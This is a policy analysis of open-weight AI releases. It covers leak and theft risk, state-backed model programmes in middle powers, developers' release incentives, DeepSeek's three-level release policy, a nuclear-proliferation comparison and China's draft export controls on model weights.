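Having fewer developers gives thieves fewer targets, but each target becomes more valuable. If five of ten companies with dangerous models drop out, the total risk of theft falls only if the risk to each remaining company less than doubles. The risk from state attacks might double, because a state with a handful of top-priority operations could concentrate them on the remaining five. But five companies would be easier for a government to help protect than ten.

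The risk of a leak by an insider probably depends more on the number of people with access to the weights than on the number of companies. Thirteen developers that each gave 30 people access would have 390 potential leakers, while five that each gave 200 people access would have 1,000. Some of RAND's experts thought a company couldn't secure its weights without cutting access to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

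A shared limit on releases would also make weights more valuable to thieves and give insiders who believe in openness a stronger reason to leak them. Open models are four to seven months behind the frontier, so they would soon match a frontier model leaked today. If every developer withheld its best models, a leaked one could stay ahead of open models for much longer.

Developers that agree to such a limit would also need security they have never had. Most of the frontier Chinese models that multipliercg knows of have published weights and no protection. DeepSeek has had little reason to guard finished models that anyone can download. If it restricts access to its flagship models, as it plans to, it will have to protect their weights from the start of training.

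## Government-backed model programmes in middle powers

Governments outside the United States and China are also paying for their own models, which adds to the number of developers that might release weights. Most of these countries are middle powers, rich or influential enough to pursue their own technology policy but without a company that leads the field. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of such efforts. In January 2026 it covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Of the language model projects, 43 had released their weights in some form or announced that they would, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's compilers.

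### Why governments want their own models

A sovereign AI programme is a state-backed effort to build models under national control. Few governments expect to become self-sufficient. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that "AI agency" is a better name for their goal, the ability to make their own choices in a field that two countries dominate. Governments typically try to secure access to foreign models and build a domestic fallback in case they lose that access. The domestic models tend to be cheap and designed for local languages.

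On 12 June 2026 American export controls cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Daily Sabah, *Who controls intelligence?*, 2026). Washington soon reversed the decision, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the loss of trust would be hard to repair. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". At a CNAS event that month, Saif Khan said he expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models over American frontier ones (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

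The Stanford memo found that the reaction abroad focused on Washington's power to switch models off, even though the episode had also drawn attention to what the models could do. Cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about sovereignty, because many governments consider them remote or less urgent than access. These governments therefore have strong reasons to want open models, and so far they worry little about misuse.

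### From scratch or on another developer's base

A programme can pre-train a model from scratch or adapt an open-weight base model, for example by training it further on text in the national language. Adapting a base model costs far less and often gives a better model for the money. But the programme has to accept the base model's licence, and it can't improve its own model much until someone publishes a better base.

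Of the 40 language-model projects in the CNAS index that disclosed their approach, 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing model and four did both. Some of the 23 projects that built on existing models used more than one, for a total of 36 uses. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five.

The table compares the main programmes. Mistral is a private company, but it serves as a national programme for France and, to some extent, for Europe.

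| Country | Leading model or models | Starting point | Release terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG), 750 billion parameters; A.X K2 (SK Telecom), 688 billion | From scratch | Open weights, in line with the project's open-source policy |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon, up to 375 billion parameters | From scratch | Weights, code and training data under the Apache 2.0 licence |
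| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | Meta's Llama | Subject to Llama's licence |
| Switzerland | Apertus, 70 billion parameters, about 6 million chip-hours | From scratch | Open weights |
| India | BharatGen | From scratch | Open weights |
| Japan | Projects aimed at the frontier, still under way | From scratch | Probably open, like most state-backed models |
| France | Mistral Large 4, about 1 trillion parameters, 3,800 Nvidia chips | Probably from scratch, like Mistral Large 3 | Open weights, but selling the model as a service needs a separate licence |

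### South Korea's competition

South Korea's science ministry began its model programme with five teams and has removed the weakest at each stage. Three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, passed the second evaluation in August 2026 (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, 2026). The ministry plans to choose two winners in early 2027.

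It is also increasing each team's allocation from 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips to about 1,000. Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* reports that renting that many for six months costs about 40 billion won per team, which is a little under $30 million. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. At 40 per cent efficiency, 1,000 of them could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, just above the European threshold, but only if the team used them for nothing else. A.X K2's reported budget of 512 chips for 70 days comes to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used. The teams intend to scale up. In an interview reported in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026), LG's Lim Woo-hyung called a much larger model an unavoidable choice for competing with the global leaders.

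Motif Technologies, the team the ministry eliminated, had the strongest of the four models in August. Motif 3 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. The ministry gave more weight to practical use, where Motif did worse than its rivals. According to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world fell from 19 points in January to 16 in August. Motif 3 still scored four points less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had in January, so it was at least seven months behind if the index's scale had not changed.

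Motif has lost its public funding but still has the engineers and the model. The same presumably applies to Naver Cloud and NC AI, which dropped out in January. The project will end with two winners, but it will have helped six companies gain experience training large models.

### The Emirates' move to its own base

In September 2025 Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university released its own base model, K2-V2, that December and rebuilt K2 Think on it in January. It presented the new version as the first fully sovereign reasoning model, according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026). However, some of the science questions used to train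 the new version came from Nvidia's Nemotron dataset.

K2 Horizon, a family of six models, followed in September 2026. The smallest can run on a watch, and the largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of which it activates for each token. The university also published the training data, code and methods, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). This goes further than an ordinary open-weight release because other developers can study how to train such a model as well as run it. Mistral, by contrast, published the weights of Mistral Large 3 but kept its training data private, which Liesenfeld (2025) criticized in a piece for the European Open Source AI Index.

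### Mistral Large 4

Mistral made Mistral Large 4 available through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It posted them on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion parameters, with roughly 52 billion active at a time, and Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026). About 3,200 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in 90 days, so a 90-day run on Mistral's cluster would have passed it even if the chips were no faster than H100s. Mistral doesn't say in its documents whether the model falls into the EU's category of systemic risk.

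Mistral says the model scores higher on Artificial Analysis's index than any other Western open-weight model, but acknowledges the leading Chinese ones score higher. Before this release, *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, put Mistral 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems.

Mistral Large 4 has a narrower licence than its predecessor. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced Mistral Large 3, a model of 675 billion parameters trained on 3,000 H200s, under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use a model commercially. Companies may modify Mistral Large 4 and use it in their business, but they need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. This restriction protects Mistral's income against cloud companies that might otherwise sell the model more cheaply, but it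 does almost nothing to limit misuse, since anyone can still download the weights.

### Which programmes could continue alone

Mistral, the Korean teams, the university in Abu Dhabi and the Swiss and Indian projects could all keep producing new models if Meta, Alibaba and the others stopped publishing theirs. They would probably progress more slowly, because they learn from other developers' published methods and data. Of these, only Mistral is on the list of 13 developers above 10^25 FLOP. The group does add several developers to the number that can reach any given level of capability, but they reach it months after the leaders, and the smaller projects perhaps a year or more after.

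Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and the other projects that only build on existing base models would not stop immediately either, since nobody can withdraw the weights they have already downloaded, but they would be refining an ageing model. Saudi Arabia's official project is in a weaker position than the UAE's, although the state oil company Aramco has trained a large model of its own.

Projects that build on existing open models also add less to the risk of a dangerous release. The general capabilities of a model built on Llama were mostly public already, so releasing it seldom adds much. The exception is when the project trains the model further in a dangerous speciality, such as finding flaws in software.

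### Why these programmes publish

Middle powers can rarely offer the best model, but they can offer one that no foreign government can switch off, which is a selling point abroad. Releasing the weights costs a programme little if its model trails the leaders, because it has less paid business to lose. Outside developers may adapt the model and find its faults for free. The governments that fund these programmes also care about adoption. Motif lost its place in South Korea's programme over usability and practical application.

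Prestige is another motive. Hugging Face called the Korean project a good example of government-led open-source policy and proposed promoting it jointly with the government. Abu Dhabi's university presents K2 Horizon as the largest fully open release in history, and its president, Eric Xing, said the most important technology of the time should be "built with the world, not kept from it". When another Abu Dhabi institute, TII (2026), released a small Falcon model in January, Faisal al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said wider access would support economic growth and research leadership.

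Some motives for releasing the weights would still apply if a national model reached the frontier. The release would bring more prestige, but the commercial cost of giving the model away would also rise. It is unclear which would matter more, because no government programme in a middle power has yet had a frontier model to release.

Only three of the 50 language-model projects in the CNAS index were clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA at its launch, Oman's Moein, and a pilot by Vietnam's Viettel. The release terms of another four were unclear. Moein is for internal government use and the Viettel pilot is for public administration, so neither needs foreign users or outside developers.

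### What could make them stop

Security concerns already affect how Mistral releases its models. The company acknowledges that Mistral Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the model's safeguards for this reason. It offers a specialized cybersecurity version only to selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense. South Korea's science ministry, which is discussing a new scheme to support top-level models, has noted that countries are beginning to treat AI models as strategic assets for national security. If South Korea comes to see its own models that way, it will have a reason to keep the best ones private. The Centre for Future Generations recommends allowing more openness only where developers have shown more safety, and warns that a single serious misuse incident could lead to restrictions on openness in general.

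The United States could also apply pressure, because most of these programmes depend on its technology. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that the chips, frontier models and cloud services behind many "sovereign" projects remain American or under American control, even when local companies run the facilities. Washington could make chip exports conditional on keeping certain weights private. The Stanford memo describes a related bargain, in which the United States would guarantee access to its frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security. According to the memo, other countries probably don't trust American guarantees enough to agree, and the bargain would work best with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

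So far the Trump administration has offered to help these governments build sovereign AI with American technology. A government that feared losing its chip supply might hold back one dangerous model. But the same fear is a reason to develop domestic alternatives, as Upstage is doing by working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI.

### If China limits its open weights

The strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from China, as the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes. The export controls China proposed in October 2026 could therefore affect many programmes that depend on foreign base models. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS described the draft controls as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

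China's draft export curbs would probably have little immediate effect. They would exempt technology already in the public domain and simplify the procedures for exporting open-source AI, for example through automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft's threshold of two trillion parameters is twice the size of Mistral Large 4, the largest model in the table. Few national projects would have the hardware to retrain a model that big, though the rule for models ranked in the world's top ten could cover smaller ones too. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not closing the supply now but is making clear that it can.

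Over a few years the effect could be larger. Before 2025 only one project in the CNAS index, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Qwen. Four more adopted it during 2025, one each quarter, with two in Thailand, one in the Emirates and one in Uganda. If that pace had continued, Chinese models would have been the base for about a quarter of new sovereign models by the end of 2027. The supply of open American models is uncertain too. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in 2026 that the company's Muse Spark model was not suitable for open release "in its current form". Alibaba had also signalled a more closed approach, although in July it promised to publish the weights of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max.

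Programmes that lose their source of base models could switch to Gemma or Mistral, keep using the models they already have, or train their own. Europe has moved towards training its own, with Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM. No new project in the index adopted a Mistral base after February 2025. Abu Dhabi's university released its own base model three months after K2 Think, though it must have started work on it earlier. Money need not be the obstacle, since DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost under $6 million in chip time. A shortage of skilled staff may be a greater one. The Centre for Future Generations reports fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy in the EU, and the Stanford memo found that many national projects lacked technical expertise or clear funding.

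Chinese limits would therefore delay the public release of the strongest models, but they could also lead more governments to set up their own training teams and give them a reason to publish. An agreement between the United States and China that left out those governments would become easier to undermine as their models improved.

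## Which capable developers would release

Most government-backed programmes in middle powers publish their models, but those models trail the leading ones by months. Developers closer to the frontier vary much more in whether they release their weights. Counting the developers that could train and publish a frontier model doesn't show how likely each one is to do so.

### Best model, older model or none

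One measure of a developer's willingness to release weights is whether it would publish its best model, only an older or weaker one, or none. A developer that publishes its best model makes its full capabilities public immediately, while one that publishes older or weaker models does so after a delay. A developer that publishes nothing adds to public capabilities only if its models are stolen, leaked or distilled.

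Of the 13 developers estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, four usually publish the weights of their best models: Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and Nvidia. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Alibaba and ByteDance have published some weights but keep their strongest models private. Anthropic has never published a Claude model's weights, and Aramco has not published Metabrain's. Huawei has published several of its Pangu models but may have stronger ones. Going by these records, four or five of the 13 would publish their best model, depending on Huawei. DeepSeek, just under the compute threshold, also usually publishes its best models.

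Releasing the weights of only older models protects less than it seems to. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk called the company's best model of 2024. On that schedule, a dangerous capability that xAI reached today would be public in about a year.

### What each type of developer gains

Developers' reasons for publishing depend mostly on how they make money.

| Type | Examples | Usual practice | Main reasons |
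|---|---|---|---|
| Closed commercial leaders | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI | Sell access to the best model; publish weaker or older ones, or none | Income from access, control over misuse |
| Challengers | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral | Publish the best model, often within weeks of launch | Users, reputation, help from outside developers |
| Chip and cloud sellers | Nvidia, Alibaba, Huawei | Varies from everything to all but the flagship | Demand for chips and cloud services |
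| State-backed laboratories | Abu Dhabi's university, the Korean teams, the Swiss Apertus project | Publish the best model | National control, prestige, adoption |
| Nonprofits | Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI | Publish weights, and often data and code | Research that others can check and repeat |

The leading closed developers would lose the most by releasing their weights, because any cloud company could sell a published model more cheaply than its developer does. Google instead publishes a family of smaller models, Gemma, and sells access to Gemini. This attracts programmers to Google's technology without competing much with its main product.

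A challenger with few paying customers loses little revenue by publishing its model's weights, and it gains attention. In a document on how its models are trained, DeepSeek describes itself as a research team that follows an open-source approach to make technology more widely available. The practice goes back to the rush to answer ChatGPT, when many Chinese laboratories started from Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out that publishing also lets Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence. For example, Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, turned out to be a version of DeepSeek-V3. These reasons to publish weaken as a challenger succeeds, because a company with a large paid business has more to lose by giving its model away. Mistral's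 decision to charge companies that resell Mistral Large 4 is an early sign of this.

Nvidia's incentive to release weights should last longer. It makes its money from chips, and companies need chips to run free models on their own machines. It would therefore still have a commercial reason to release the weights of its Nemotron models if they caught up with the best in the world. Alibaba's incentive is weaker because rival clouds can host Qwen as easily as its own can.

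Nonprofits are the most committed to openness but the least able to reach the frontier. The Allen Institute's OLMo models, for example, were trained with far less compute than the European threshold. Nonprofits would matter for a shared limit set at a fixed level of capability, because the cost of reaching a given level falls every year.

### OpenAI and Meta change course

A developer's release record can go out of date quickly. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, because it feared people would use it to generate misleading text. It released the full version that November, then did not release the weights of another language model for almost six years. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on openness. He added that not everyone at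 the company agreed.

OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, the larger with about 120 billion parameters. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model came close on reasoning to o4-mini, a closed model released that April. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private. A rival's success had led OpenAI to go from publishing no weights to publishing those of a weaker model.

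Meta moved the other way. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford openness because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Alexandr Wang called unsuitable for open release in its current form. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, while Zuckerberg urged the American government to lower barriers to open models, the Hindustan Times reported.

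Glimmer didn't restore Meta's old policy of releasing its strongest models. Mistral claimed in October that Mistral Large 4 outscored every other Western open-weight model, which would include Glimmer, and Mistral Large 4 itself trails the best closed models. OpenAI started out releasing no open models and Meta started out releasing its best one, but within about a year both were selling a strong model and publishing a weaker one. This looks like a stable commercial compromise for the largest companies. Meta's release of its strongest Llama models up to 2025 is therefore no longer a good guide to what it would do with a frontier model.

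### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Public support for open weights is even weaker evidence of what a company would publish. The first version of the joint statement of 24 July 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The list grew quickly, and a later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250, including new signatories OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

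Every American or European developer among the 13 except Anthropic signed the letter, directly or through a parent company. But only two of those signatories, Nvidia and Mistral, usually publish their best models. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power and shared datasets, but the letter doesn't commit any company to publishing anything. They also recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialized models elsewhere. A company could follow that recommendation while selling its best model and giving away a smaller one.

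The signatories' main safety argument is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas anyone can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei replied that he doubted open weights help with safeguards on balance.

The disagreement depends on how closely AI models resemble open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a web server, the people running it want the correction, so publishing the code helps them. Someone who downloads a model to plan an attack doesn't want a better safeguard and won't install it. The signatories' argument is therefore strong for accidental faults and for research, but much weaker for deliberate misuse, where Amodei has the better case. Both sides have a financial interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells only closed models,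 while Nvidia and Microsoft profit when other companies run open ones.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published rules for its releases on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. It applies both to publishing weights and to offering a model through a website or API.

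For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release reduce the danger enough. They then assign the model one of three levels for that risk by comparing it with a reference set of open-weight models and another of frontier models.

| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
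|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish once the model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Weights stay private unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

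A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, staff estimate how much risk remains after safeguards and how far it is from the line. They record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the release adds to existing risk, including cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release.

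DeepSeek repeated its commitment to open weights in the same document, saying they speed up research, let users keep data under local control and reduce dependence on any single system. It also promised a model card (a short public description of the model) with each release, summarizing the safety results and giving the reasons for the release decision.

### What the policy commits DeepSeek to

The policy's default is not to publish models at L3, its top level, and staff who want to publish one have to make a case for it. But DeepSeek itself sets the red line, measures how far the model is from it, decides whether that margin is large enough, and keeps the record of the margin internally. 程 notes that nobody yet knows how to quantify the margin, so two careful teams could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

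An ethics committee oversees DeepSeek's risk management policy. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. DeepSeek was less open in September 2025, when *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* (South China Morning Post, 2025) revealed that the company had run such tests without announcing them. However, an evaluator that the company hires can't stop a release. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep their self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

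The tests without guardrails are a sensible requirement because the filters around DeepSeek's own service aren't included with the weights. IT之家 and 程 list these tests among the L2 conditions, while 刘 describes them as applying to every model DeepSeek plans to publish. In either case, a model tested without the filters is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a user can undo that training by fine-tuning. OpenAI tested gpt-oss more stringently by deliberately training it to misbehave before measuring the danger. DeepSeek would learn more about its weights if it did the same.

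### When a rival releases first

A model's level can fall without the model changing, because the levels depend on other companies' models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a cyber test, the best frontier model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 65. DeepSeek's model is at L2, so the company needs the committee's approval to publish it. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 66, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval.

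A good argument for this rule is that if a stronger model is already public, releasing DeepSeek's adds little danger, and withholding it would lose the company users for almost no benefit. But the rule makes DeepSeek's restraint depend on its least cautious competitor. If every other developer adopted the same policy, a single company that ignored it would lower the requirements for all of them. A series of models, each slightly weaker than the strongest one already public, could also all pass at L1, and each would give people another capable model to modify. DeepSeek could catch this with its record of cumulative risk, but only if it acts on what it records.

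The frontier can move too. Open-weight models trail it by about four to seven months, so DeepSeek's next flagship will probably be at L2 for most risks, where the strict rule for L3 doesn't apply. But 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January for safety reasons. If the leaders' pauses last, DeepSeek could catch up and have to keep a model private under its own rules. If the pauses end and the frontier moves ahead again, the same model could drop back to L2, and DeepSeek could publish it with the committee's approval.

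Even at L3, the restriction applies only to publishing the weights. DeepSeek could still sell access to the model through its API, and rivals could use that access to distil some of the model's skills.

### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have disclosed

Other Chinese developers have also become more cautious, mainly about cyberattacks. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. China proposed its export controls the same month. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) describes how several developers responded.

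Alibaba restricted access the most, releasing its newest flagship Qwen model without weights only months after promising to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems. The warnings helped those organizations prepare but did not reduce the model's capabilities.

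The reductions last longer after release when the companies removed attack material from the training data than when they trained the model to refuse, because users can easily undo refusal training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing the material balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk.

These measures also make capability tests harder to interpret. For example, K3.1 Pro may trail Claude Opus 5.5 at building working attacks partly because Moonshot chose to limit it. A test of the published model can't show whether the developer was unable to build a capability or removed it, so an estimate of who could release a dangerous cyber model may leave out a company that has the skill but has chosen not to use it.

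### Nuclear weapons as a test of the distinction

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how many of those able to do something dangerous go on to do it. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel, which has never confirmed having weapons, was probably a seventh. Nine countries have them today, and South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them, so ten countries have built their own.

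Far more countries could have built nuclear weapons than did. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make them. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach later counted roughly 30 that had at some point built plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the hardest steps. On those figures, between a quarter and a third of the capable countries armed themselves. Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil and Argentina gave up weapons work, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure.

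Assuming in 1963 that capable countries would build nuclear weapons would have led to a forecast of about three times too many nuclear powers. Assuming that capable AI developers will release their weights could lead to a similar overestimate, since only four or five of the 13 developers currently publish their best models. Kennedy presented his numbers as what could happen if diplomacy failed, and the lower total is partly the result of treaties, alliances and pressure. This suggests that governments can reduce the willingness to use a capability even as it spreads.

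### Where the comparison fails

Partial restraint worked for nuclear weapons because each bomb stays with the country that built it. A world with nine nuclear powers is safer than one with 25. With model weights, one release gives the capability to everyone, so it would make little difference whether a third of the capable developers published or all of them did. The closest nuclear equivalent to a release is the network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which sold equipment and designs for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The buyers still had to build and run the plants themselves, and Libya never succeeded. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

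Other governments also had time to respond to nuclear programmes. Producing enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large plants and years of work, which gave the United States a chance to discover the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes and press for them to be shut down. By contrast, a company that has trained a frontier model can publish the weights within hours, and outsiders may not learn of the decision until they are online.

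The incentives also differ. Building a bomb costs a country billions and risks sanctions, while a challenger that publishes a strong model gains users and outside help and breaks no treaty. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Developers have no equivalent agreement on weights, so the share that holds back could easily be smaller than the nuclear record suggests. A developer that regrets a release also can't recover the copies, whereas South Africa was able to dismantle its bombs.

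## Counting governments instead of companies

Governments decided whether to build nuclear weapons, so the nuclear record is a count of states. Counting governments might suit AI too. A company normally chooses whether to publish its weights, but if the state it operates in can forbid the release, the state has the final say. The 13 developers estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP are based in four countries, so a shared limit might need the consent of four governments instead of 13 companies. This works only if each government has the power to stop a release, learns about it in time and wants to stop it. In late 2026, none of the four clearly meets all three conditions.

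### What each government can do now

The table shows what each government could do about a planned release in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI, Nvidia | Voluntary testing before release, for closed models only; export rules don't cover published weights |
| China | Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Moonshot, Z.ai | Compulsory registration before export; licences proposed |
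| France, under EU law | Mistral | The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but developers don't need its approval to publish |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | The state owns most of the company and could simply instruct it |

Governments that pay for a model can also influence its release without any special law. The United Arab Emirates and South Korea have so far used this influence to encourage open weights. South Korea has less influence over its teams, because a company that leaves the programme, as Motif did, no longer depends on the ministry's money.

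### China's draft catalogue

China has gone furthest towards licensing releases. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. The six include software that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law.

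A model's weights would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an American law firm's analysis:

- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The same licence would cover the model's source code, architecture and training techniques, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by sharing those instead of the weights.

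For now, the size test covers more models than the compute test. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, no released Chinese model had reached an estimated 10^26 FLOP of training compute as of 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had passed two trillion parameters. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just under the threshold. Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion.

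The ranking test is the hardest to predict. It can use rankings of overall performance, specialized skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A cheap model could therefore need a licence because it is popular. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, was the most-used model in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The test applies on the day of export, so a model could also fall outside it once enough rivals overtake it.

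The draft restricts open release less than other exports. Technology that is already public is exempt. A company publishing a covered model for the first time would receive an "automatic licence", and the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the company could export almost as soon as it reported the release, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Companies could sell access through an API or an app without a licence. The automatic licences would not apply to the banned entries, so China could still block the release of, for example, a tool built to write malicious code.

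It is unclear how much control the automatic licences would give the ministries. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China has no procedure for issuing them for technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects the ministries mainly to monitor releases, but warns that they could later use the system to delay or block releases, or to influence which ones go ahead. In 2025 the ministries disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing ordinary export licences slowly.

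### Registration and what followed

The licences are only a proposal, but companies have had to register exports since 16 October and must do so until the final catalogue comes into force. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires a company to register before it transfers a listed technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The company has to name the recipient and the destination, a requirement that doesn't suit a file anyone can download. But the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which according to ChinaTalk may refer to open-source releases. Companies judge for themselves whether they need to register.

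Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence, and the announcement includes no procedure for refusing a registration. But a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV wrote in late October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, notes that her publication had not verified the post. If the post is accurate, officials may already be treating registration as a form of approval.

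Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version since. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, though the law firm may have written it earlier.

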